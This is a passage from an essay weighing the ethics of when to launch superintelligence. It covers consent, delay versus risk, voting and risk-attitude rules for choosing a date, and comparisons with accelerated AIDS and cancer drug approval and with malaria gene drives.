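Häggström accepts that informed consent, as doctors understand it, doesn't suit large engineering projects. If everyone on Earth had to agree, one refusal would stop any project, and technological progress would halt. If fewer had to agree, those who refused could not opt out, and Hansson thinks it would then be wrong to call the arrangement informed consent. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well, and he says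 neither condition holds now.

In his 2026 essay on Bostrom's paper, Häggström considers it reasonable to require agreement from a "solid majority" of the world's population before anyone launches a superintelligence. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which he thinks suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset".

He is right that the paper does not discuss consent. Bostrom has since replied to a similar criticism in an online discussion, saying that the patient would presumably make the final decision about surgery, but that someone could still analyse the trade-offs to help the patient choose. He added that the decision about AI will probably not come from the most legitimate process. This is a fair defence of doing the calculations, but it also means that their results do not give anyone the authority to act.

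People would need to know the total risk they were agreeing to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that the highest extinction risk he would accept from continued AI development is 2%, which he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström discusses this figure and warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Voters who accepted the risk of one release would not necessarily have accepted the risk of the others.

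In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the demand for consent to the people whom an early launch is supposed to help. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families and countrymen in severe danger for the chance of a cure. Nobody has asked the families and countrymen either. The patient surveys described earlier are not evidence of such consent, because the patients were choosing risks for themselves. A person who would accept a 50% chance of dying in an operation might refuse if their children had to undergo it too.

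### Delay without consent

The strongest reply is that nobody has asked people who are dying whether they agree to wait. Bostrom's central point is that people will also die if things continue as they are. A government that postponed a launch would be choosing that course for people who might have preferred the risk of launching. If a launch needs their consent, a delay seems to need it too.

Defenders of delay can answer that consent is normally required for doing something to people, not for leaving them alone. A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate but not to refuse. This answer is convincing if the surgeon chooses not to operate, but weaker if someone else stops a willing surgeon from operating on a willing patient. Enforced delay resembles the second case, except that the technology would also put people at risk who have not agreed to it.

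Neither launching nor waiting will ever have everyone's agreement, so the lack of consent alone cannot settle the choice. The number of people each would endanger still matters. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If a year of safety work lowered the risk that a launch would kill everyone from 20% to 18%, it would prevent 160 million deaths on average. Waiting a year would then prevent far more deaths than it allowed, even if a successful launch could have saved all 62 million. If the work lowered the risk by only half a percentage point, it would prevent 40 million deaths on average, and on the same assumption waiting would allow more deaths than it prevented.

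A delay also lets most people change their minds later, whereas nobody could reverse a failed launch. But a one-year delay is just as irreversible for someone with six months to live, because they would die before it ended.

### The 97% deal

In the now-or-never model, killing 97% of people to give the other 3% about 1,400 years of life each has the same value as taking a 97% risk of killing everyone. A reader of Bostrom's paper used this equivalence to argue that Bostrom's reasoning would permit something monstrous.

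The reader then argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse. If 3% of people survive, they can have children and continue much of what is valuable in human life, but if everyone dies, nobody can. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the mass killing to the gamble. The killers could avoid unfairness by choosing their victims at random, or avoid breaking up families by sparing whole groups of relatives and friends together.

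Bostrom replied that the simple model gives only a break-even point and does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also argued that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good. Another difference, he said, is that a lottery would give people equal chances but extremely unequal results, which many egalitarians care about.

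The reader answered that the problem does not depend on the 97% figure. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. The equivalent deal would kill about a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. That is less extreme, but few people would accept it.

Frick's version of contractualism gives a better explanation of why the cases differ. He argues that anyone carrying out a plan with several stages must be able to justify each stage to everyone at the time. A lottery for 1,400 years of life might improve everyone's prospects before the draw. But once the losers are known, the organisers have to kill particular people who now have nothing to gain, and could not justify the killing to them. A launch has no such stage, because nobody learns who will die and then goes on to kill them. The lottery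 also involves some people dying for the benefit of others, which does not happen in Bostrom's gamble.

The comparison therefore shows that two plans can give everyone the same life expectancy even though only one is permissible, but it does not prove that the gamble is as wrong as the killing. Frick's test also does not remove the reader's worry about future generations, since the gamble could still leave the world with no people.

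### Acceptance that comes from deprivation

Even if many sick and poor people agreed to an early launch, some would do so only because their lives were so bad. A notorious memo from 1991 shows why that is troubling. Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed the internal memo, which suggested that the Bank should encourage polluting industries to move to poor countries. Its reasons were that illness and death cost least where wages are lowest, that a little pollution does less harm in places that are still clean, and that people worry more about a tiny increase in the risk of prostate cancer where they live long enough to get it than where a fifth of children die before the age of five. After the memo leaked, Summers described the passage as ironic. José Lutzenberger, Brazil's environment secretary, called its reasoning "perfectly logical but totally insane".

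The claim that badly-off people have less to lose from a launch resembles the memo's reasoning. A defender of the memo can also appeal to consent. Suppose residents of a rich town would each pay $1,000 to get rid of a waste plant, and residents of a poor town would each accept it for $100. If the towns are the same size and agree on $300 per resident, both consider themselves better off. But the poor town accepts so little because its people badly need the money, and its officials may keep most of the payment.

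The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be exploitative even if both sides agree to it and gain from it. A driver stuck in a snowstorm may willingly pay an outrageous price for a tow because the alternative is to freeze, but the tow-truck owner still takes unfair advantage of the driver. Developers who offered poor people a small share of the gains in return for a high risk of death would be doing something similar, particularly if they could easily afford better terms.

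Desperation alone does not make consent invalid. A surgeon can rightly accept consent to a dangerous operation from a cancer patient who has run out of other treatments, because the surgeon did not cause the cancer and cannot offer anything safer. Poverty is often different, because governments and companies that could relieve it by other means cannot treat the resulting willingness to take risks as freely given. Acceptance by people with an incurable disease therefore counts for more than acceptance by people whose main problem is poverty.

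A research project at Stockholm University proposes that the strength of someone's right against a risk should depend on their attitude to risk, since that attitude shows how much they value what the right protects. This respects differences between people and would give cautious people a stronger claim against the launch of a risky technology. But if hardship had made someone more willing to take risks, they would get less protection than a comfortable person.

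The objection to these arguments is that they are paternalistic. A comfortable philosopher who disregards a poor or dying person's choice because hardship influenced it may leave that person with nothing better. Wertheimer similarly asked why, if the tow-truck owner may drive past without stopping, it is worse for him to offer help at an unfair price, which the driver would prefer to no help. A ban on unfair offers makes sense if it leads to fairer ones, but if it only ends the offers, it leaves the people it was meant to protect worse off.

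The objection to paternalism is a good reason to take poor and sick people's choices seriously, but it cannot justify launching a risky technology. Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. Stopping a person from endangering others is not paternalistic, even if that person's own acceptance of the risk is rational. Even if a billion people accepted the danger, they could give up only their own right to complain.

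Launching a risky technology against people's wishes could itself be paternalistic. Häggström imagines a supporter of Bostrom's calculations who says that most people are confused about what they really want, and that an early launch would serve their true preferences. Häggström rejects paternalism that offers people very long lives with a 95% chance that everyone dies, though he does not reject paternalism in every case.

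Separable risks avoid much of this conflict. For example, a dying person can try an experimental drug without endangering others. Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend brain preservation, in the hope that later medicine could revive the patient. Nobody knows whether that would work, but only the person who chooses it bears the risk.

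## Choosing one date for people who want different dates

A technology that endangers everyone can have only one launch date, so people who want different dates cannot all get the one they want. Suppose a population has three equal groups like the people in the earlier timing example, with 10, 40 and 60 years left to live. If the risk today is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and success gives 1,400 years of life, the groups prefer delays of 0.3, 9.4 and 12.7 years respectively.

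### Five ways to choose

The table shows the date that each rule picks and the number of years each group can then expect, to the nearest ten.

| Rule | Delay | Risk at launch | 10 years left | 40 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any group can block further delay | 0.3 years | 48% | 700 | 720 | 720 |
| Largest sum, counting the first group double | 3.8 years | 34% | 640 | 850 | 880 |
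| Largest plain sum | 5.9 years | 27% | 570 | 890 | 930 |
| Majority vote | 9.4 years | 19% | 450 | 910 | 980 |
| Any group can block a launch | 12.7 years | 13% | 350 | 900 | 1,000 |

A planner who maximises the plain sum assumes that a year is worth the same whoever gets it, and that one group's gain can make up for another's loss. If the launch comes after 5.9 years instead of 9.4, the first group gains about 120 expected years and the other two lose about 20 and 50. Counting the first group double brings the launch forward by another two years, but the model provides no basis for choosing that weight.

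A majority vote gives 9.4 years because each group's prospects improve as the date moves later, up to its favourite date, and then get worse. The groups with 40 and 60 years left would vote down anything earlier, and the groups with 10 and 40 would vote down anything later. This assumes that everyone can vote and votes in their own interest. Many people with 60 years left are children. If that group could not vote, the other two would tie over any pair of dates between 0.3 and 9.4 years.

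A vote also does not measure how much each voter has at stake. If the people in the first group had two years left instead of ten, the majority would still choose to wait 9.4 years, by which time almost all of that group would be dead. A planner maximising the sum would launch immediately.

The effect of a veto depends on whether people can block a launch or a delay. If every group must agree to a launch, the group with the most time left sets the date, and only 28% of the first group, who are dying, live to see it. If every group must agree to a delay, the dying set the date at 0.3 years. A planner who wanted to make the worst prospects as good as possible would also choose 0.3 years, because the dying have the worst prospects at any later date.

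All three groups would do better with a launch after 5.9 years than if they drew lots, even though a lottery might seem fairer than any of these rules. If each group had a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite date, the groups could expect about 500, 840 and 900 years.

Making the groups equal in size gives the dying more influence than they would have in most real populations. If only a tenth of people had ten years left and the rest were split evenly between the other groups, the plain sum would be largest after 9.5 years, almost the same date as the majority's. Counting the dying double would bring the date forward to 8.2 years.

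### Whose attitude to risk should count

These calculations treat everyone as neutral about risk. Buchak's theory, described earlier, allows people to be more cautious or bolder than that, so a planner needs to decide what attitude to take on their behalf. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) considers an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would slightly relieve a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. People could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk they do not know.

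Under Buchak's Risk Principle, a person choosing for someone else should use that person's own attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If a pulled muscle were very unlikely, even a cautious chooser should apply heat. Knowing that most people would take a risk does not justify taking it for someone else if a sizeable minority would refuse. Her reason is that people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification than people who end up well off.

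Nobody knows the risk attitudes of eight billion people, so the principle seems to require caution about a launch. The objection is that this caution overrules the worse off in particular. Suppose a now-or-never launch has a 70% risk, and success gives 60 good years. A risk-neutral person with ten years left should accept the gamble, because its expected value is 18 years. A planner who uses the cautious risk function r(p) = p² values it at only 5.4 years and refuses. For a person with 40 years left, the planner's caution makes no difference, because even the risk-inclined person in the earlier example would refuse a risk above 56%.

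Caution matters much less when the launch can wait. With 1,400 years to gain, the same cautious risk function lengthens each group's preferred delay by less than a month, because waiting also carries the risk of dying before the launch. But if success gives only 60 years, caution lengthens the preferred delay for the person with ten years left from 2.0 years to 3.1.

Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a bold risk for someone else, and that this is easier to justify when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. That would help justify a planner acting for people who are dying. But a launch also risks the lives of people who have good options, and Hecht's argument does not similarly justify endangering them.

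### Three approaches to choosing for others

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma 2022) reviews this debate using the example of a patient who can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The patient loses only 1.8 years on average with the second treatment, but a cautious patient might prefer the first. A doctor could choose by the patient's attitude to risk, by one attitude that morality requires for everyone, or by any reasonable attitude, including the doctor's own. Nicholas Makins defended deferring to the patient's attitude in 2023, according to Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*.

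Thoma finds no agreement among philosophers, and the psychological evidence does not settle the matter either. She cites a meta-analysis in which people's choices for others had little to do with what they predicted those others would choose. People also were not consistently more cautious for others than for themselves.

Thoma thinks the answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. If cautious people value safety for its own sake, a planner who gambles for them deprives them of something they care about, even if the gamble succeeds. If caution is only a way of getting other things, such as more years of life, a planner who uses a different reasonable way may still be serving their interests. She adds that a cautious person might even like to have someone more daring act for them.

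She also questions why Buchak's principle treats caution and boldness so differently. Buchak's reason is that worse outcomes need more justification. But a dying person could ask for a justification too, because refusing the gamble on their behalf makes their early death certain. Thoma reports disagreement here too, since some philosophers think vulnerability is a reason for extra caution.

When everyone faces the same launch, its date can't match both a cautious person's attitude to risk and a bold person's. Thoma describes a proposal to allow a public risk if it is acceptable under the population's average attitude to risk. Dying people would then not have to wait until the most cautious person accepted the launch, but they would still be bound by a typical person's caution.

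Buchak's own theory of justice can support an earlier launch. She imagines people choosing a distribution without knowing their place in it, and gives them the cautious attitude her principle requires, so they give more weight to whoever ranks lowest. With r(p) = p² and three groups of equal size, the lowest group gets five-ninths of the weight, the middle one three-ninths and the highest one-ninth. Ranking the groups in the first table by their prospects and applying these weights gives a delay of 3.0 years.

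However, Buchak's argument covers only distributions whose outcomes are certain. If people treat their unknown place and the unknown result of the launch as one large lottery, the same caution gives a delay of about six years, almost the same delay as the plain sum gives. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Buchak's reasoning commits her to a particular way of handling uncertainty, which can override preferences that all rational people share. Her principle therefore gives no clear launch date.

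### When caution favours extinction

A cautious planner does not always try hardest to prevent extinction. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that a moral choice should reflect the combined risk attitudes of the people it affects, with more weight on those who are risk-averse. He applies this to two imaginary charities: the Happy Future Fund, which tries to secure a long and happy future for humanity, and the Quiet End Foundation, which tries to bring about a painless extinction.

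The first charity's efforts to prevent extinction also make a long and miserable future more likely. In an invented example, a happy future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a miserable future −100, with probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5%. A very large donation to the Happy Future Fund changes these probabilities to 28%, 66% and 6%. The expected value rises from 20 to 22, so a risk-neutral donor should give. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value falls from −3.5 to −3.8, because the extra chance of misery outweighs the larger extra chance of happiness.

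Pettigrew concludes that if the rest of the argument is right, a risk-averse donor should support the Quiet End Foundation. In a later abstract, for *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he expects many readers to take this conclusion as proof that one of the argument's moral assumptions is false, but says he is agnostic.

His calculation includes everyone who might ever live, unlike Bostrom's, but the same problem can arise for people alive now. In Bostrom's basic model, the worst result of a launch is death. If a launch could also leave people alive in misery for centuries, a cautious planner would give that possibility the most weight and might reject a launch even if it was very unlikely to kill anyone.

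### Agreeing for different reasons

A date would be easier to justify if everyone agreed on it, but people may agree on one only because they disagree about the danger. Suppose one person has 10 years left to live and believes a launch today has a 65% risk, while another has 40 years left and believes the risk is 25%. If both expect the risk to fall by a tenth each year, both will want to wait 2.8 years. If the true risk is 45%, that date suits neither of them, because an immediate launch would be best for the first person and a delay of 8.4 years would be best for the second.

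The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hope that foreign goods and habits will replace their old way of life. Others expect so little traffic that the bridge will add some convenience without ending that way of life. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge, because the two groups' reasons conflict. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

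Mongin's argument does not show that the agreed choice is wrong. Someone who learns that the agreement is spurious still has to find out who is right about the facts. Mongin also distinguishes the claim that a shared preference shows what is best from the democratic principle that a people may decide for itself. A unanimous vote could therefore give a government authority to launch on a particular date without showing that the date is good.

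Even people who reason well from the same general knowledge can agree on something false. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, replacing the ball after each draw. Neither sees the other's ball. Someone who draws white will think the other person probably drew black, and therefore that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. If both say "odd", an observer who knows how they reason can infer that both drew white, so the number is even.

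Two laboratories could make a similar mistake before a launch. Each might find a different fault in a system that can survive one fault but not two. Each would consider the system safe if it assumed that the other had found nothing. They could avoid the mistake by sharing their results before giving a verdict, just as the people with the urn would change their answers if they heard each other's.

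### Grandparents and grandchildren

Concern for family can bring people's preferred dates closer together. In the three-group example, a grandparent with 10 years left wants a delay of 0.3 years, and a grandchild with 60 years left wants 12.7. If each counts the other's expected years half as much as their own, the grandparent wants 2.4 years and the grandchild 6.8. If they count each other's years fully, both want 4.2.

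Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out across a population. He finds the effect of friendship harder to predict, because the very old may have outlived many of their friends and the very young have not had time to make many.

The example partly supports him. If the two relatives care about each other equally, the date that maximises the sum of their interests stays at 4.2 years, whether or not the planner includes their concern for each other. But the concern does not cancel out in a vote, because it changes the date each of them would vote for. The concern may also be one-sided. If grandparents cared about their grandchildren and got no similar concern in return, the grandparents would accept a later date, but the grandchildren's preferred date would not change.

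Including these concerns also gives extra weight to people whom many others love. The interests of a child with four devoted grandparents would count several times, but a lonely old man's would count only once. Buchak leaves concern for others out of the choice behind the veil because it would give some people's interests too much weight. People can still give up some of what they are fairly owed for someone else's sake, so a grandparent could support a later date without a planner assuming that all old people would.

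### Delay and haste by those in charge

In Bostrom's basic model, healthy decision-makers do not postpone a launch forever, although he worries that they might. A person with 40 years left to live launches once the risk falls to 19%, and so would a successor with 40 years left.

The worry is more serious when the risk of dying rises with age. The middle-aged person in the earlier example has about 40 years left, and their yearly chance of dying doubles every eight years. With a 50% risk of a failed launch, they plan to wait 19 years, when they will be much older and ready to launch. But if people of their original age keep replacing them, each new group will have little to fear from waiting slightly longer. The launch then comes after about 38 years, when the risk of failure is below 1%.

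About 92% of the original planners would have survived a 19-year delay, but only about 60% live to see the launch after 38 years. Of the people with a life expectancy of ten years at the start, roughly one in ten would have survived 19 years, and almost none survive 38. The delay ends in this example, but lasts twice as long as the original planners intended.

Endless delay could also happen because people often give immediate downsides far more weight than distant ones. Officials might sincerely support a launch in five years, then decide against it when the day came. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but always balks at the last moment.

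Developers who hope to profit from being first may have the opposite bias. Suppose a healthy developer has 40 years left and a one-in-five chance each year of being beaten by a rival, which would halve the value of success for the developer. Waiting a year is then about as bad for the developer as a 12.5% chance of death, so the developer should launch at any risk up to 54%. At a 50% risk, the developer would launch immediately instead of waiting 9.4 years.

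Such a developer prefers nearly the same date as a dying person but isn't badly off, and so has no claim to priority on that ground. The developer also has a reason to cite the dying in public, so people should be wary of arguments for speed from those who would profit from it. A profit motive does not show that the argument is wrong, just as officials' good health does not show that they are wrong to wait.

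A society could limit both biases by setting an acceptable level of risk in advance and giving old and ill people a say in that decision. Successors who wanted to postpone the date would then have to explain why they were changing the limit. Someone without a stake in the launch would also have to measure the risk, because a developer in a hurry could otherwise understate it.

### Compensation when the loss is death

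Economists sometimes defend a policy that harms some people by saying that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Launching after 5.9 years instead of 9.4 seems to pass this test, since the dying gain about 120 expected years and the others lose about 70 between them. But the dying cannot give any of those years to the others.

Any payment to people who wanted a later date would have to come before the launch, since nobody would survive a failure to receive it. The payment could make the years before the launch more pleasant, but it could not restore the decades that a healthy 20-year-old would lose if the launch failed.

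Money is also poor compensation to dying people for a delayed launch, because they have little time to spend it. Some would value leaving it to their families, but a person with no family might find no sum large enough.

Medicine would be a better form of compensation because it replaces some of what people lose from a delay. In the three-group example, treatment that raised the first group's life expectancy from 10 years to 13.4 would make a launch after 9.4 years as good for them as a launch after 5.9 years without treatment. To make the later launch as good for them as their favourite date, treatment would have to raise their life expectancy to 18.9 years. No such treatment exists for many diseases of old age, and people with those diseases are also the most likely to die during a delay.

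## Drug approval, gene drives and solar geoengineering as test cases

People have made the argument for speed about technologies far less dangerous than superintelligence. Dying patients have demanded unproven drugs, scientists have proposed altering mosquitoes to save African children from malaria, and some researchers think that dimming sunlight would help the world's poor most. A patient can take a drug without exposing anyone else, but altered mosquitoes would affect a whole region and dimmer sunlight would affect everyone on Earth. The risks of mosquitoes and dimmer sunlight are therefore closer to the shared risk of launching superintelligence.

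### How AIDS activists won earlier access to drugs

In the 1980s AIDS killed almost everyone who developed it, and AZT, the only approved drug against the virus, was often highly toxic. Since 1962, US law had required manufacturers to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was effective as well as safe. Levi (1991), in *Unproven AIDS Therapies*, describes three phases of trials. The second usually took up to two years and the third one to three, which was longer than many patients could expect to live.

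On 11 October 1988, members of ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) and allied groups protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster research and approval. ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts the number of protesters at about 1,500. The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*, written at the time, puts it at 1,000 and reports that the protesters shut the agency down for the day.

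ACT UP also had a detailed proposal called the parallel track. Once a drug had passed its first safety trials, people who could not join the later trials and had no good alternative would be able to get it. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's main institute for AIDS research, at first thought this would draw volunteers away from the trials. As Levi recounts, activists persuaded him that it would not have to if only people outside the trials were eligible. Some patients were also joining trials just to get a drug and then breaking the rules. Fauci endorsed the idea in June 1989 without warning his colleagues, and within weeks the rest of the government's health leadership had accepted it in principle.

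Drug companies and senior regulators allied with the activists, but saw early access as a step towards the lighter regulation they already wanted.

The first drug to reach patients this way was ddI. Mark Harrington (1996), one of the activists who campaigned for it, writes that 16,000 people took it outside the trials. The FDA approved it in 1991 because it slightly raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. A year later, a trial showed a modest health benefit. In 1992 the FDA formalised this kind of decision as accelerated approval. A company could sell a drug for a serious illness based on its effect on a surrogate measure, such as a cell count or tumour size, if the company promised to run further trials to confirm that patients benefited.

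In the only solid study of how the next drug, ddC, affected patients' health, twice as many people died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. The FDA approved ddC for use with AZT, on thin evidence that the combination might be better than AZT alone. Harrington says that ddC's maker, Roche, never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised. When the FDA's advisers met in 1994 to consider another drug, d4T, their chair asked an agency official whether evidence was required, and he said no.

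Harrington and some of his colleagues in the Treatment Action Group (TAG) concluded that they had helped to create a system in which patients could get new drugs but nobody could tell them whether to take the drugs. In June 1994 TAG and three other organisations asked the FDA not to invite an early application for Roche's saquinavir, which fewer than 300 people had taken, none of them for as long as six months. Other activists were furious. But Roche doubled the size of one of its main trials, and Abbott ran a trial of its drug ritonavir using a design TAG had proposed. In 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS, and the FDA approved the drug almost immediately.

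The ritonavir trial shows that better evidence need not take longer to gather. If a treatment is very effective and the patients are very ill, a large trial can produce a clear result within months. Harrington thinks a larger trial of ddI could have produced one in six months instead of three years.

In this case the worse off clearly did ask for faster approval, but those who asked were not typical. Levi notes that gay men were already politically organised when the epidemic began, unlike patients with most other diseases. Harrington complains that the most vocal activists had excellent health care and were "intoxicated with access", while most people with HIV lacked such care and did not want to take toxic drugs of unknown value. Gregg Gonsalves, another member of TAG, recalls in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that the movement's mantra was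 "Access AND answers". He says one of the great regrets of his life is that opponents of regulation took up the call for access and dropped the call for answers.

### How much error a dying patient should tolerate

A regulator can mistakenly approve a drug that does not work, which exposes patients to side effects for nothing, or reject one that does, which denies them the benefit. Regulators conventionally allow an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2017), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, argued that this figure should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which multiplies the harm from each mistake by its probability and looks for the trial design with the lowest total.

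For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the estimated best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which kills more slowly and less often, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax. These percentages are the chance that an ineffective drug is approved, not a patient's risk of death, so they are not directly comparable with the launch thresholds in earlier sections.

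A simplified version shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a drug is as likely to work as not, and approving a useless drug does k times as much harm as rejecting an effective one. Let z be the result of the trial, measured in standard errors, so that useless drugs score zero on average and effective ones score δ. The regulator minimises expected harm by approving any drug that scores above

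z = δ/2 + ln(k)/δ

The next table uses δ = 2.8, the value for a trial that would detect an effective drug 80% of the time at the usual threshold.

| Harm from approving a useless drug, relative to rejecting an effective one | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that an effective drug fails |
|---|---|---|
| Five times as great | 2.4% | 20.5% |
| Equal | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| One-fifth as great | 20.5% | 2.4% |

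The usual 2.5% is therefore about right if a false approval is five times as bad as a false rejection. A person who will die within months without treatment would lose little from a useless drug but a lot if a good one is rejected, so for them the ratio is probably reversed. This applies the first premise of the argument for an early launch to standards of evidence. The full analysis adds the second premise by including the patients who die while the trial is running, so it favours smaller and quicker trials for the deadliest diseases.

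The results are sensitive to guesses about untested drugs. For advanced brain cancer, the method gives a threshold of about 48% if roughly a third of the candidate drugs work, but only 19% if a fifth of them do. If useless drugs caused no harm, most drugs would qualify for approval after hardly any testing.

### What happened to drugs approved early

Accelerated approval has existed long enough to check how often the early evidence was right. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a study of 46 approvals that the FDA granted between 2013 and 2017, each for one use of a cancer drug. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit. The FDA had nevertheless given regular approval to 63%. Companies had withdrawn 22%, and the remaining 15% were still in trials. Maestro Database's *clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated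 approval* (2024) adds that 19 of the 46 had improved neither survival nor quality of life in their confirmatory trials.

A drug whose benefit has not been confirmed may still work, and a low success rate may be worth accepting if the successes are large. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what patients gained from early access. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for people over 65, received a cancer drug during its early access period. Together they gained about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each. But more than half of them took drugs that did not prolong survival, 17% took drugs for uses that companies later withdrew, and three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the gain. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion.

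*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. For most of the drugs studied, patients taking them in ordinary practice had better outcomes than patients on existing treatments. Three of the four authors work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. Comparisons outside randomised trials can also mislead if healthier patients get the newer drug.

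For seriously ill patients, the first two premises hold up well. On average they gained from taking the chance, and many would have died waiting. The third is weaker, because early access to a drug did not lengthen most patients' lives. The fifth barely applies, since nobody had to take the drugs. Still, the risk did not fall only on the patients who chose it. Other people paid for the treatment, and once a company can sell its drug, it has less reason to finish the trials that would show whether later patients should use it.

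### How a gene drive spreads

Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures in UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*. Most of the victims were young children in Africa. A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that could reduce the number of mosquitoes able to carry the disease.

A mosquito has two copies of most genes and normally passes a given copy to half its offspring. A gene drive sits in one copy and makes an enzyme that cuts the other. The cell repairs the cut using the copy with the drive as a template, so both copies end up containing the drive. This can raise the share of offspring that inherit the gene from 50% to more than 99%, as the entomologist Abdoulaye Diabaté explains in The Conversation's *Genetically modified mosquitoes and malaria in Africa*.

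The leading design disrupts a gene called doublesex. Mosquitoes with one altered copy can still breed and pass it on, but females with two cannot bite or lay eggs. TRT World's *Malaria mosquitoes wiped out with genetic tweak in lab trials* describes a 2018 experiment at Imperial College London in which no females were left after eight generations and the caged population died out. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports similar results from later tests in large cages that imitated natural conditions, and from tests of a second design that also produced far more males than females.

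The drive spreads quickly because its share of the gene pool almost doubles in each generation while it is rare. If 1% of the copies of a gene carry the drive and carriers pass it to 99% of their offspring, its share will be about 2% after one generation, 14% after four and more than half after seven. An ordinary gene that gave the mosquitoes no advantage would still be at about 1%.

For the same reason, one village cannot opt out of a gene drive. In *Genetically modified mosquitoes could one day end malaria* (Akwagyiram, 2024), Diabaté says that a fairly small release would sustain itself and could suppress an area's mosquitoes within two to five years. He counts this as an advantage, because the mosquitoes would reach places that health workers cannot. But they would also reach places where people had refused them, and a village that had agreed could not later withdraw. The sterile males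 that his team released in Burkina Faso in 2019 left no descendants, so the people living nearby could decide on that release for themselves in a way that they could not for a gene drive.

### Who speaks for people at risk of malaria

Diabaté has a strong claim to speak for people at risk. He grew up in a part of Burkina Faso where malaria returns every rainy season, and at age three he survived the disease, which killed two of his cousins. He led the Burkina Faso team of Target Malaria, the research consortium behind much of this work. But money and expertise have also come from outside the country. Imperial College is one of the consortium's bases, the Gates Foundation had put close to $100 million into gene drives by 2018, and the US military's research agency had spent tens of millions more.

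Opponents also speak for the people affected. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition in Burkina Faso that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium because removing mosquitoes could have unpredictable effects on the environment. The ETC Group, an international campaign organisation, has warned of damage to food webs and farming. Researchers answer that the species they target play a small part in the ecosystem. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, takes neither side. He thinks African countries should own the data, assess the evidence themselves and make the final decision, and he asks who would be liable for any harm.

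Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030, but no longer in Burkina Faso. The country's authorities suspended its work in August 2025 and later ended the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria says it had complied with national law since 2012. A military government made the decision, so it is poor evidence of what the families most exposed to malaria wanted. Work continues in other countries, including Uganda, where scientists are studying genetically modified mosquitoes that produce mostly male offspring but carry no gene drive.

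International bodies have repeatedly considered a moratorium and not adopted one. At a UN biodiversity conference in 2018, governments called for precaution and case-by-case assessment. In October 2025 the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include governments and conservation groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. They adopted a policy that allows such work under strict assessment. IUCN votes do not bind governments, so each country still has to decide for itself, even though the mosquitoes would cross its borders.

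Most of the premises hold better for gene drives against malaria than for superintelligence. Waiting clearly does harm, because children die of malaria every day. If the mosquitoes disappeared, everyone in the area would benefit without buying anything, so it would be hard to exclude the poor. A child who dies at three is also worse off by any measure of lifespan. The fifth premise, about whether a society may impose a shared risk without everyone's agreement, remains unsettled. Young children cannot ask for a faster release or refuse one, so others have to speak for them, and so far those who do have not agreed.

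### The claim that solar geoengineering would help the poor most

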